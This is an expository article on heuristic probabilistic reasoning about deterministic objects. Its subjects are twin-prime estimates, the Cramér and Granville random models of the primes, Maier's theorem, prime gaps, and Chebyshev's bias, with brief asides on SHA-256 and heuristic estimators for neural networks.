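# When heuristic probabilistic reasoning about deterministic objects goes wrong

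## Assigning probabilities to mathematical facts

Heuristic probabilistic reasoning means estimating facts about a deterministic object by treating it as if chance had produced it. Number theorists use it to guess how many primes of some kind exist. Cryptographers use it to judge how hard a hash function is to break, and some AI researchers use it to estimate what a neural network will do on untested inputs. These objects are all deterministic, meaning that their definitions fix everything about them. The number 1,000,003 is prime, for example, and chance plays no part in that. Mathematicians have nevertheless been assigning probabilities to such facts for a century, usually with good results.

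Mathematicians have not always felt comfortable assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published some of the best-known estimates of this kind in 1923, and remarked in a footnote that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics". Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, quotes the line and mostly agrees with it, treating the estimates as educated guesses that are useful for planning a computer search but of very little value as mathematics.

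A probability assigned to a mathematical fact describes somebody's state of knowledge. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The task is to find the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120, and add the twenty digits. Someone without a calculator has no reason to favour any digit over another, so they estimate each one as 4.5 and the total as 90. When they learn that the first digit is 5, their estimate rises to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty digits it is 78, the right answer. The total was fixed throughout, so the estimate changed only because the person learned more. The first estimate was off by 12, which is reasonable because the sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13.

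### The presumption of independence

A random model is a random object that people study in place of a deterministic one, in the hope that what holds almost surely (with probability 1) for the model also holds for the real object. A random model of the primes can be based on the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about one in 14. The model is a random set that includes each whole number n > 2 independently with probability 1/ln n. Questions about this set are often easy to answer, while the corresponding questions about the primes are often intractable.

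Most of the ease comes from treating each number as a separate, independent coin flip. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) name this step and state it as a general rule. If one has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how A and B are related, one estimates the probability of both as P(A)·P(B), and revises it if a connection turns up. They argue that anyone who has to name a number has no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hopes to apply such reasoning to neural networks, and they would like an algorithm (a "heuristic estimator") that makes the revisions by fixed rules. But the rule itself is old and common. They roughly estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three quarters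 of the open problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists.

In 2012, Terence Tao stated two versions of the rule. His "basic heuristic" is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His "advanced heuristic" is that events with an obvious correlation, but no further suspected one, should behave as if they were independent once the cause of that correlation is taken into account. Tao called the whole rule extremely vague, because someone has to decide what counts as an obvious reason, and most of the problems come from that decision.

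Given an infinite list of statements, we expect only finitely many to be true if their heuristic probabilities have a finite sum, and infinitely many if the sum is infinite. For events that really are random and independent, this rule is a theorem, the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Caldwell illustrates it with the Fermat numbers, 2^(2^n) + 1, which grow so fast that their chances of being prime add up to only about 2/ln 2, or 2.9. Hardy and E. M. Wright conjectured on this basis that only finitely many Fermat numbers are prime.

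### Twin primes up to one million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs, was still open in September 2026. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Between 31 August and 3 September, that distance fell from 246 to 186, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra making the last improvement, according to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Proving the conjecture this way would require lowering the distance to 2. The heuristic argument takes only a few lines to predict that there are infinitely many twin primes, and it also estimates how many there are below a given number.

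If n is a random whole number up to N, then n and n + 2 are each prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat these two events as independent, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)², so we expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8 and the estimate is 5,239 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude but is 36% too low.

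Part of the shortfall comes from divisibility by small primes. If n is an odd number then n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Caldwell corrects for this one prime p at a time, comparing the chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 with the chance that p divides neither of two unrelated random numbers:

- For p = 2 the chances are 1/2 and 1/4, so the estimate needs a factor of 2.
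- For p = 3, n has to avoid two of the three possible remainders, which leaves 1/3 against 4/9, a factor of 3/4.
- For p = 5 it is 3/5 against 16/25, a factor of 15/16.

The later factors approach 1, and the product of all of them, which number theorists call a singular series, converges to about 1.32. This calculation applies the advanced heuristic by accounting for the remainders and then presuming independence for everything else. It raises the estimate to 6,917.

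The estimate is still 15% short because the formula treats every number up to a million as if it were close to a million. The logarithm of a thousand is half the logarithm of a million, so primes are twice as common near a thousand as near a million, and twin primes are roughly four times as common. The integral 1.32 · ∫ dx/(ln x)², taken from 2 to N, accounts for this changing density and gives 8,248, which is 79 too many.

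| Estimate of the twin primes up to 1,000,000 | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independence alone, N/(ln N)² | 5,239 | −36% |
| The same, times 1.32 | 6,917 | −15% |
| 1.32 times the integral | 8,248 | +1% |
| True count | 8,169 | |

The agreement is closer for larger numbers. There are 1,177,209,242,304 twin prime pairs up to 10^15, and the corrected integral differs from that count by less than one part in a million. *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) supports the formula with statistics for numbers as large as 10^600.

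The first calculation gives the same estimate for pairs (n, n + 1), 5,239 pairs up to a million, because each member is again prime with probability about 1/ln N and the product is the same. The probabilities also add up to infinity, so with probability 1 there should be infinitely many such pairs. In fact there is exactly one, (2, 3), because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

The correction for small primes immediately exposes the error for the pairs (n, n + 1). For p = 2, the chance that neither n nor n + 1 is even is zero, so the whole product is zero. Casselman's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* gives a slightly less obvious case, the triples n, n + 2, n + 4. One of the three is always a multiple of 3, so 3, 5, 7 is the only such triple of primes. These errors are easy to fix for someone who already knows to look at remainders. But the uncorrected argument is the same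 for the pairs (n, n + 2), where the conclusion that there are infinitely many prime pairs is almost certainly right, and for the pairs (n, n + 1), where it is absurd.

### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano, Neyman and Xu distinguish two sources of uncertainty in an estimate like this. The first is chance. By the naive calculation, a pair between 10,000 and 10,100 has about a 1 in 100 probability of being a twin prime, so we should expect about one twin prime pair in that range. There are four, but neither none nor several would be very surprising. Even a fully correct model leaves this kind of uncertainty, and its probabilities describe how much.

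The other is defeasibility, meaning that a consideration nobody has noticed yet could overturn the estimate. The pairs (n, n + 1) are their example. The argument gave probability 1 to a falsehood, although its arithmetic was correct. The stated probability measures uncertainty from chance, given the independence assumption, and leaves out the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

The count of twin primes up to a million shows how badly a model's error bars can understate its actual error. An independence model that uses the correct varying density but omits the factor 1.32 gives an expected count of about 6,250, with a standard deviation of about 79. The true count is about 24 standard deviations higher, so anyone who trusted those error bars would have judged it impossible. With the factor included, the expected count is 8,248 with a standard deviation of about 91, and the true count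 is less than one standard deviation away. The factor comes from a fact about remainders that no one could have learned from the first model's error bars.

When a heuristic gives an impressive probability, most of the doubt may be about its assumptions. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues consider the primes in a short interval starting at e^N, where N is one billion and the interval has length 1000N. About one number in a billion there is prime, so they expect about 1,000 primes, and they are quite confident of a number between 500 and 2,000, "barring some yet-undiscovered regularity in the pattern of prime numbers". If each number in the interval were prime independently with that probability, a count below 500 would be about 16 standard deviations below the mean. Practically all of the doubt is therefore about whether such a regularity exists, and there is no formula for the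 probability of that.

### How the method differs from sampling

This kind of reasoning differs from ordinary statistics, in which one checks some cases and extrapolates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Mike Winer, Alignment Research Center, June 2026) illustrates the difference with an example. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) = +1, since 10 = 2 · 5, and λ(12) = −1, since 12 = 2 · 2 · 3. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ(i) over all i up to 2^30, which is a little over a billion.

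A statistician would draw m numbers at random and average their λ values. This assumes that the numbers outside the sample resemble those in it.

The heuristic approach presumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another, so the estimate of S before any computation is 0. Evaluating λ at the same m numbers replaces m of the guesses of 0 with known values and leaves the other guesses unchanged. The new estimate is therefore the sum of those values divided by 2^30. If m is 1,000 and the sum is 40, the statistician's estimate is 0.04 and the heuristic estimate is about 0.00000004.

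If the presumptions hold, the heuristic estimate is typically off by about 0.00003, while sampling noise alone puts the statistician off by about 0.03. But if they fail, the statistician's estimate is the better one. For example, if 60% of all the numbers had an even number of prime factors, S would be 0.2. The statistician's estimate would be close to that, but the heuristic estimate would stay near zero. Winer acknowledges that an estimator of this kind "could have terrible performance". The Alignment Research Center bets that whenever an independence claim fails, some further argument explains the failure and could be used to correct the estimate.

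Relying on these presumptions looks safe for λ. Winer notes that the first is a theorem and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was open in June 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the hypothesis on 20 November. Strictly, the Riemann hypothesis limits the whole sum to roughly the size that the same number of coin tosses would produce. This is weaker than independence of the individual values, but the estimate of S needs only this limit.

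Heuristic reasoning also differs from ordinary probability theory, which studies objects that really are random. A theorem about a random set of integers is as certain as any other theorem, and the heuristic step is applying its conclusion to the primes. A single calculation can also involve both real chance and presumed independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu imagine placing 15 frictionless balls at random on the left half of a pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and asking whether most of them are still on the left after 20 seconds. The starting positions are random by stipulation. After that the balls follow exact laws and collide with one another, and treating their positions as independent is only a presumption. That presumption makes it easy to estimate the probability as 50%.

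### SHA-256 and pseudorandomness

The same authors apply the presumption to a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles a message into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, outputs 256 bits. Either some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros or none does, but trying all 2^256 inputs (about 10^77) is infeasible.

Estimating the probability that at least one of 2^256 inputs to SHA-256 produces all zeros takes three presumptions of independence. The first is that the inputs to each operation inside SHA-256 are independent, which makes essentially every intermediate value evenly distributed, so each output bit is 0 with probability 1/2. The second is that the 256 output bits are independent of one another, so any given input produces all zeros with probability 2^−256. The third is that the outputs for different inputs are independent, so the probability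 that at least one input produces all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), which is very nearly 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

Unlike the twin prime conjecture, this question remains very uncertain even if every presumption is sound, because the expected number of successful inputs is exactly one, and a quantity that averages one is often zero.

The usual justification for treating SHA-256 as random is that its outputs are pseudorandom, meaning that they are deterministic but a stated class of tests cannot distinguish them from random outputs. The class must be specified because no fixed, published function can pass every test. A good hash function should pass many tests, such as counting how often each output bit is 1 or looking for correlations between input and output bits. But the code of SHA-256 is public, so a test that runs the code and compares the results will immediately distinguish it from a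 random function. The primes fail a far simpler test, since all but one of them are odd, and they look random only after we account for constraints on their remainders such as this one.

### The ways an estimate can be wrong

"The heuristic failed" can mean several different things, and some of them are much worse than others.

- The constant can be off. N/(ln N)² grows at the right rate for twin primes, and leaving out the factor 1.32 does no harm to the conclusion that there are infinitely many.
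- A formula can be right over long ranges and wrong over short ones. Christiano, Neyman and Xu mention correction terms that noticeably change the expected number of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 but make no difference in the limit.
- Typical behaviour can be right while the tails are wrong. The longest run of numbers without a prime depends on many unlikely things happening together, and a slight dependence that hardly affects the average can compound there.
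- The estimate can be wrong about whether something exists at all. Caldwell gives the numbers 3^n − 1, for which the naive sum promises infinitely many primes. They are all even, and the only prime among them is 2.
- Someone may choose the case. A probability of 2^−256 describes an input that nobody picked with the function in mind. An attacker who has read the code can go looking for the inputs on which it behaves least like a random function, and an average over all inputs gives no protection against that.

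## The random model of the primes and where it fails

The random set used above in place of the primes, which includes each whole number n independently with probability 1/ln n, is called the Cramér model. Harald Cramér introduced it in 1936 to study the gaps between primes, and number theorists still use it for first guesses. Several of its predictions are wrong, and mathematicians have traced most of these errors to regularities in the primes that the model leaves out.

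### What the Cramér model gets right

The model predicts the number of primes well. Up to one million, it has 78,627 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 269. The actual number of primes is 78,498, about half a standard deviation lower. For larger x, *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) points out that the model's count almost surely stays within about √x of the integral ∫ dt/ln t, and that the same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, which confirmed the prediction ninety years after Cramér made the model.

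The model's finer predictions about the count deserve less trust. *Critical probabilistic characteristics of the Cramér model for primes and arithmetical properties* (Weber, 2021) shows that the model's largest deviations are almost surely of size √(2x · ln ln x / ln x), but are smaller when x is restricted to a sparse sequence of values. No known result about the primes matches this, and Weber asks whether it is another deficiency of the model.

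The model also predicts the spacing of the primes. Each number just after a large prime p has about a 1 in ln p chance of being prime, so the average gap is about ln p. The chance that the next λ·ln p numbers are all composite is (1 − 1/ln p)^(λ ln p), or about e^(−λ). About 37% of gaps should therefore be longer than average, and about 5% should be more than three times the average. Mathematicians expect the actual primes to follow this distribution. *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals* (2026) studies a folklore conjecture that extends the prediction to values of λ that grow almost as fast as ln p.

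Cramér was most interested in the longest gaps. Soundararajan gives the calculation in *Small gaps between prime numbers*. The chance that a gap after n is longer than c(ln n)² is about e^(−c ln n), which is n^(−c). Multiplying by the chance that n is in the set gives 1/(n^c · ln n). The sum over all n is infinite if c is below 1 and finite if c is above 1. By the Borel–Cantelli argument used earlier for Fermat numbers, the model has infinitely many gaps longer than 0.99(ln n)² and only finitely many longer than 1.01(ln n)².

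Cramér proved that the largest gaps up to x in the model are about (ln x)², and suggested that for the real primes "some similar relation may hold". This size is plausible, since the longest gap below a million is 114, after the prime 492,113, and (ln x)² is 191 at x = 1,000,000. But the bounds that have been proved are much weaker. Cramér showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, gaps are at most of the order of √x · ln x. At x = 10^18 that is about 40 billion, up to a constant factor, while the model's figure is 1,718.

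### Small primes and the singular series

The Cramér model contains about 500 triples n, n + 1, n + 2 up to a million, and infinitely many in all. No such triple of primes exists, since 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. In general, for any prime p, the only prime divisible by p is p itself, whereas the model's members are spread evenly over all p remainders on division by p.

Hardy and Littlewood's formula of 1923 corrects for this. Take a pattern H of k distinct whole numbers h₁, …, h_k, such as {0, 2} for twin primes. They conjectured that the number of n up to x for which n + h₁, …, n + h_k are all prime is approximately

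𝔖(H) · ∫ dt/(ln t)^k, taken from 2 to x,

where the singular series 𝔖(H) is the product, over all primes p, of

(1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k.

Here ν(p) is the number of different remainders that the members of H leave when divided by p. The numerator is the chance that p divides none of n + h₁, …, n + h_k for a random n. The denominator is the chance that p divides none of k independent random numbers. In effect, the Cramér model sets 𝔖(H) to 1 for every pattern.

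For twin primes, ν(2) is 1 and ν(p) is 2 for every odd p. This gives the factors from the earlier calculation, 2, 3/4, 15/16 and so on, whose product is 1.3203. For the pattern {0, 6}, both members leave the same remainder on division by 3, so the factor for 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, and pairs of primes that differ by 6 should be twice as common as twin primes. For {0, 1, 2}, the factor for 2 is zero, as it was for the pairs n, n + 1.

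The formula remains a conjecture for twin primes, but Ben Green and Terence Tao proved its analogue for a large family of patterns with more than one free variable, such as the evenly spaced primes n, n + d, n + 2d, n + 3d (recounted in Pandey and Woo, 2023, *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes*). Number theorists also assume unproved cases to get more precise results. *Rough numbers between consecutive primes* (2025) proves that almost every gap between consecutive primes includes a number with no prime factor smaller than the gap's length and, assuming a form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, estimates how many gaps are exceptions.

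The Cramér model gives the right spacing even though it gets nearly every individual pattern wrong. Patrick Gallagher found the explanation, and Soundararajan works through it in *The distribution of prime numbers*. The singular series differs from pattern to pattern, but its average over all patterns of a given size approaches 1. For pairs, the series is 0 at every odd distance, 1.32 at distances 2 and 4, and 2.64 at distance 6. Its average over distances 1 to 30 is 0.97. The number of primes in a short interval depends on all these distances together, so the model's errors largely cancel. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds uniformly enough, it implies the model's spacing law.

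### How far to sieve

The Cramér model takes the density 1/ln n from the prime number theorem. One could instead try to derive the density from the same reasoning about small primes. Any composite number up to x has a prime factor no larger than √x. If divisibility by different primes were independent, the proportion of numbers up to x that are divisible by none of the primes up to √x would be the product of (1 − 1/p) over those primes.

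For x = 1,000,000, the product is taken over the 168 primes below 1,000 and equals 0.08097. It predicts 8,097 primes between 900,000 and 1,000,000, which is 12% more than the actual 7,224.

Franz Mertens proved that the product over primes up to √x is approximately 2e^(−γ)/ln x, where γ = 0.5772… is Euler's constant. The factor 2e^(−γ) is 1.1229, so the estimated density stays about 12% above the true density near x, however large x is. Over the range from 1 to a million, the excess is only 3% (80,965 against 78,331 actual survivors) because primes are more common among the smaller numbers, but the excess over the range from 1 to x also tends to about 12% as x grows.

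The independence assumption fails here because the range is too short. Divisibility by 3 and by 5 is exactly independent over any 15 consecutive numbers, but exact independence for all 168 primes requires a block as long as their product, which has 416 digits. In a range of a million numbers, some combinations cannot occur. For example, no number up to a million is divisible by three different primes above 100, although independence would give each such combination a positive probability.

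Hardy and Littlewood objected to this kind of argument in *Partitio numerorum. III* (1923), in a passage that Banks and colleagues quote. They observed that one could equally well sieve by all the primes up to n instead of stopping at √n, "in which case we should obtain a probability half as large". This alone, they wrote, was "enough to show the unsatisfactory character of the argument". Both versions describe the primes correctly, since a prime n has no prime factor except itself. Yet for n near a million, the argument gives a density of 8.1% if the sieve stops at √n and 4.1% if it continues to n. The true density is 7.2%.

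George Pólya later suggested stopping at x^0.5615, where the exponent is e^(−γ). When x is a million, this means sieving by the primes up to about 2,340. This cutoff gives the right density, but the only reason to choose it is that we already know the density from the prime number theorem.

The error would be larger for twin primes, because both numbers have to survive the sieve. The factor 1.1229 enters twice, so the estimate is 26% too high. The Hardy–Littlewood formula avoids this by using the sieve only to find the ratio between the probability that all the numbers in a pattern survive and the probability that the same number of unrelated numbers do. The wrong factor cancels in this ratio, and the formula takes the density of the primes from the prime number theorem.

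### Maier's theorem

The singular series corrects the counts of individual patterns. One could still hope that the Cramér model is right about the number of primes in an interval, where many patterns average out. In the model, the interval from x to x + y almost surely contains y/ln x members, with a relative error that tends to zero as x grows, provided that y grows faster than (ln x)². For every fixed A > 2, this gives a definite prediction:

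- However x is chosen, the interval from x to x + (ln x)^A contains approximately (ln x)^(A−1) primes, and the relative error tends to zero as x grows.

Atle Selberg had shown that the Riemann hypothesis implies this for almost all x. According to Soundararajan, the prediction for all x was widely believed until the mid-1980s. Helmut Maier refuted it in 1985. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) states Maier's theorem that for every A > 1 there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large x, some intervals of this length contain more than 1 + δ times the predicted number of primes and others contain fewer than 1 − δ times that number.

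Maier's proof arranges numbers in a table and counts the primes in it twice.

1. Take P to be a product of many primes smaller than ln x, and take h to be a power of ln x. P is then enormous compared with h.
2. Put the number rP + j in row r and column j, where j runs from 1 to h and r runs from about x/P to 2x/P. Each row is an interval of h consecutive numbers just after a multiple of P. Each column is a sequence of numbers spaced P apart.
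3. Count by columns. If j shares a prime factor with P, that prime divides every number in column j, so the column has no primes. Let φ(P) be the number of remainders that share no factor with P. The prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions says that each of these gets an equal share of the primes, so every remaining column contains about x/(φ(P) · ln x) of them.
4. Count by rows. If the Cramér prediction is right, each of the x/P rows contains about h/ln x primes.
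5. Compare the totals. They agree only if the proportion of numbers from 1 to h that share no factor with P is φ(P)/P.

The proportion φ(P)/P is the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes p that divide P, which is the independence estimate for a sieve. This estimate is exact over P consecutive numbers. But h is far smaller than P, and over a short range such an estimate can be wrong by a constant factor, as it was for the sieve at one million.

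Soundararajan gives an example that needs little calculation. Let P be the product of all primes between (ln x)^0.9 and (ln x)/100, and let h be (ln x)^2.5. For large x, φ(P)/P is close to 0.9. To find the true proportion, start with 1, subtract the numbers divisible by one of the primes, and add back those divisible by two of them, which the subtraction removed twice. No number up to h is divisible by three of the primes, because their product would exceed (ln x)^2.7. The proportion is therefore

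1 − ln(10/9) + ½(ln(10/9))² = 0.90019.

So the table contains about 0.02% more primes than the row count predicts, and at least one row must have an excess at least that large. The excess is tiny, but it does not shrink as x grows, so it refutes the prediction. If h is instead (ln x)^3.2, every product of three of the primes is below h, while every product of four is still above it. The calculation then has one more term, the proportion drops just below 0.9, and some rows have too few primes.

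A different P gives larger deviations. Pandey and Woo use the product of all primes up to some z, with h = z^u. The true proportion is then e^γ·ω(u) times the independence estimate, where ω is the Buchstab function, which equals 1/u for u between 1 and 2 and satisfies a simple differential equation after that. This correction factor is 0.89 at u = 2, which is 1/1.1229, the sieve error from the previous section, and 1.005 at u = 3. As u grows, the factor crosses 1 infinitely often, with smaller and smaller swings, which yields both excesses and shortages for every A.

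The count by columns is delicate because mathematicians cannot prove that the primes divide equally among the columns for every large P. A hypothetical "exceptional zero" of a function related to the Riemann zeta function could make the division unequal. Pandey and Woo show that there are arbitrarily large P for which this does not happen, which is enough for the argument.

Maier's theorem refutes the claim that the count is right in every interval once A is above 2. It is consistent with Selberg's statement about almost all x, because the rows of the table start just after multiples of P, and such intervals are a vanishing fraction of all intervals. It is also consistent with the model for A between 1 and 2, where the model has intervals that deviate from the average, including empty ones.

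The same method works beyond the primes. Other mathematicians have found the effect in sums of two squares, and *An uncertainty principle for arithmetic sequences*, by Granville and Soundararajan, uses Maier's tables to show that a wide class of sequences must be irregular either in short intervals or in short arithmetic progressions. Pandey and Woo prove such irregularity for patterns of primes. Giving each pattern its correct Hardy–Littlewood density is therefore not enough if the model treats the pattern's occurrences as independent.

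### Typical intervals vary less than the model predicts

Maier's intervals are rare extremes. Across typical intervals, the model is wrong in the other direction, because it predicts more variation in the number of primes than there is.

If each prime p is counted with weight ln p, an interval of length h has an expected total of about h. For intervals that start below N, the Cramér model gives this total a variance of about h · ln N. Soundararajan shows that the Hardy–Littlewood formula instead gives about h · ln(N/h), which is about half the Cramér variance when h is √N.

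The two variances differ because the singular series averages slightly less than 1. For distances up to 30, the average was 0.97. For pairs of numbers in an interval of length h, the shortfall is about (ln h)/h, which is negligible for the typical gap between primes. But the interval contains about h² ordered pairs, and their shortfalls add up to h · ln h, which is the difference between the variances.

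Hugh Montgomery and Soundararajan assumed a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, with errors of about √x, and calculated the higher moments of the weighted count. These match the moments of a normal distribution with mean h and variance h · ln(N/h). Their calculation covers each moment only up to a certain length of interval, but they conjecture that the result holds for all h from slightly more than ln N to slightly less than N. Numerical data support the conjecture. A separate calculation from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function gives the same variance, so the Cramér model is more likely to be wrong here than the Hardy–Littlewood formula.

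### Granville's model and the random sieve

Andrew Granville repaired the model in 1995 by no longer treating divisibility by small primes as random. Between x and 2x, his model discards every number with a prime factor below a bound slightly smaller than ln x. It then includes each remaining number n independently, with a probability just enough above 1/ln n to restore the right overall density. This gives both the Hardy–Littlewood formula for every fixed pattern and Maier's fluctuations.

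Granville's model also predicts longer maximal gaps than Cramér's. Let Q be the product of all primes below the bound, and consider an interval of length y, about (ln x)², that starts just after a multiple of Q. The numbers without small factors sit in the same positions in this interval as they do between 1 and y. There are about y/ln y of them, because they are essentially the primes up to y. A typical interval of the same length has 1.1229 times as many. With fewer candidates, the model is more likely to select none of them as prime. Multiples of Q are scarce, but there are x^(1−o(1)) of them up to x, enough for this rare event to happen. Granville's model therefore almost surely has gaps of at least about 1.1229(ln x)², while Cramér's almost surely has none that long beyond some point.

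In Granville's model, chance still decides separately for each number that survives the first step. Banks and colleagues instead randomize the sieve. The sieve of Eratosthenes removes the multiples of each prime p, which are the numbers that leave remainder 0 when divided by p. The random sieve chooses a remainder at random for each p and removes the numbers with that remainder. A number n is in the random set if it survives for all p up to about n^0.5615, Pólya's cutoff, which gives the right density. Nothing else is random once the remainders are chosen, so different numbers depend on one another in much the way real primes do.

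| | Cramér model | Granville's model | Random sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decides | Whether each number is in the set | Whether each number without small factors is in the set | Which remainder each prime removes |
| Prime tuples | No singular series | Hardy–Littlewood formula, with a weak error term | Hardy–Littlewood formula, with errors as small as about √x |
| Intervals of length (ln x)^A, A > 2 | Count always close to the average | Maier's fluctuations | Maier's fluctuations |
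| Longest gap up to x | (ln x)² | At least 1.1229(ln x)² | At least 1.1229(ln x)² |

The entries for the longest gap in the repaired models say "at least" because the exact size depends on a deterministic problem. The problem is to choose one remainder for each prime up to about √y so that removing the numbers with those remainders from an interval of length y leaves as few numbers as possible. Removing the multiples of each prime leaves about y/ln y. Number theorists generally believe that no choice leaves far fewer, and in that case the constant is exactly 1.1229 in both models. But the best proved lower bound on how many are left is smaller by a factor that grows with y, so much longer gaps remain possible. Banks and colleagues show that if exceptional zeros exist, the longest gap in the random sieve, divided by (ln x)², is unbounded. Few mathematicians expect such zeros to exist, but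 nobody has ruled them out.

Banks and colleagues also prove, without using any random model, that a set of numbers must have gaps of nearly the order (ln x)² if it satisfies a sufficiently uniform version of the Hardy–Littlewood formula. An averaged version that covers larger patterns gives the full order. So gaps of roughly Cramér's size are better supported than Cramér's model.

### What the record gaps can show

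The best-known record is the gap of 1,132 after the prime p = 1,693,182,318,746,371, where the ratio of the gap to (ln p)² is 0.9206. A search of all primes up to 4·10^18 found no larger ratio except for the gaps after 2, 3 and 7, and *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) still gives 0.9206 as the largest observed value.

This is below both 1 and 1.1229. Although it is closer to Cramér's constant of 1, it is not good evidence for his conjecture. Both constants describe the largest ratios that recur however far one goes, so no finite list of gaps can rule out either one.

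The approach to the limit is also very slow. Banks and colleagues report that numerical data strongly support a formula proposed by Cadwell, in which the longest gap up to x is about ln x · (ln x − ln ln x). The ratio of this formula to (ln x)² tends to 1 but is only 0.91 at 10^18. That shortfall of 0.09 is nearly as large as the difference between the two constants, and at 10^100 the shortfall is still more than 2%.

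The shortage of candidates behind Granville's constant has not appeared yet either. At x = 10^18, (ln x)² is about 1,718, and its square root is about 41. An average interval of 1,718 numbers contains about 249 with no prime factor up to 41. The interval just after a multiple of all those primes contains 255, which is slightly more than average rather than 11% fewer. Even when (ln x)² is a million, so that x has more than 400 digits, the counts given earlier show a shortage of only about 3%. Other intervals may have fewer candidates, but finding those with the fewest is the unsolved sieve problem again.

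Proofs do not settle the constant, because the proved lower bounds are still far below (ln x)². In 2014, Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao showed that the longest gap is at least a constant times

ln x · (ln ln x) · (ln ln ln ln x) / (ln ln ln x).

Freiberg describes two improvements from 2026, both by OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the last two factors by 1/(ln ln ln ln x). GPT-6 Astra then proved a bound of the order

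ln x · (ln ln x)² · (ln ln ln ln x) / (ln ln ln x)².

This is a large advance after very slow progress, but (ln ln x)² still grows much more slowly than the missing factor of ln x.

Some applications do not depend on the constant. The Skolem problem is to find a method for deciding whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, such as the Fibonacci numbers, ever reaches zero. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* argues that such a method exists if the gaps between certain "good" primes obey a bound like Cramér's. Any constant multiple of (ln p)² would suffice, so the dispute over whether the constant is 1 or 1.1229 does not matter here. The argument does require that no gap be much longer than this, and the random sieve leaves more room for doubt about that requirement.

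### A prime-finding algorithm that relies on a conjecture

The choice of model can also affect what can be guaranteed about an algorithm. Harvey's *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) gives new methods for listing all primes up to N. The fastest takes about N · ln ln N steps, ignoring smaller factors, while the best earlier method on the same theoretical machine took about N · ln N. But the new method is certain to succeed only under an unproved conjecture about how many "square-primes", a class of integers defined in the paper, lie in short intervals. Harvey considers the conjecture very likely to be true and extremely difficult to prove.

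Maier's theorem means that a Cramér-style calculation is weak support for a claim about every short interval. A method that assumed such a claim could miss primes without anyone noticing. Harvey's algorithm outputs "FAIL" if it cannot complete its list of primes, and a single "FAIL" would disprove the conjecture. Any list it does produce is correct whether or not the conjecture is true.

Harvey also gives two methods that do not need the conjecture. One uses random choices and is slower than the fastest method by a factor of roughly ln ln N. It fails at most half the time, and can be run again if it does. The other uses no randomness and is slower by a factor of roughly √(ln N). None of the three is practical yet, mainly because they need far too much memory.

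## Small biases in the primes, and data that mislead

Every odd prime has the form 4n + 1 or 4n + 3. The random models described so far treat the two forms alike, and in the long run they are equally common, by the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions. But Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that there are usually slightly more primes of the form 4n + 3 up to any given number. Number theorists call this Chebyshev's bias.

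*Prime Number Races* (Granville and Martin, 2006) reports that there are 4,808 primes of the form 4n + 3 up to 100,000 and 4,783 of the form 4n + 1. Primes of the form 4n + 1 first take the lead at 26,861, lose it at the next prime, 26,863, and do not lead again until 616,841.

The size of the lead is unremarkable. If a fair coin decided the form of each of the 9,591 odd primes up to 100,000, the two counts would typically differ by about 98, and the actual difference is 25. But the coin model cannot explain why the same form leads nearly all the time.

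### Why the form 4n + 3 usually leads

Bernhard Riemann's method of counting primes estimates a weighted total up to x, in which each prime counts as 1, the square of each prime as 1/2, the cube as 1/3, and so on. On average, the forms 4n + 1 and 4n + 3 have equal shares of this total. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so the squares of odd primes all belong to the form 4n + 1. That form must therefore have fewer primes on average, by about half the number of odd primes up to √x. For x = 100,000 there are 64 of these, so the predicted lead for the form 4n + 3 is 32.

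For large x the predicted lead is about √x/ln x. The actual lead fluctuates around this value:

lead / (√x/ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 · Σ sin(γ ln x)/γ.

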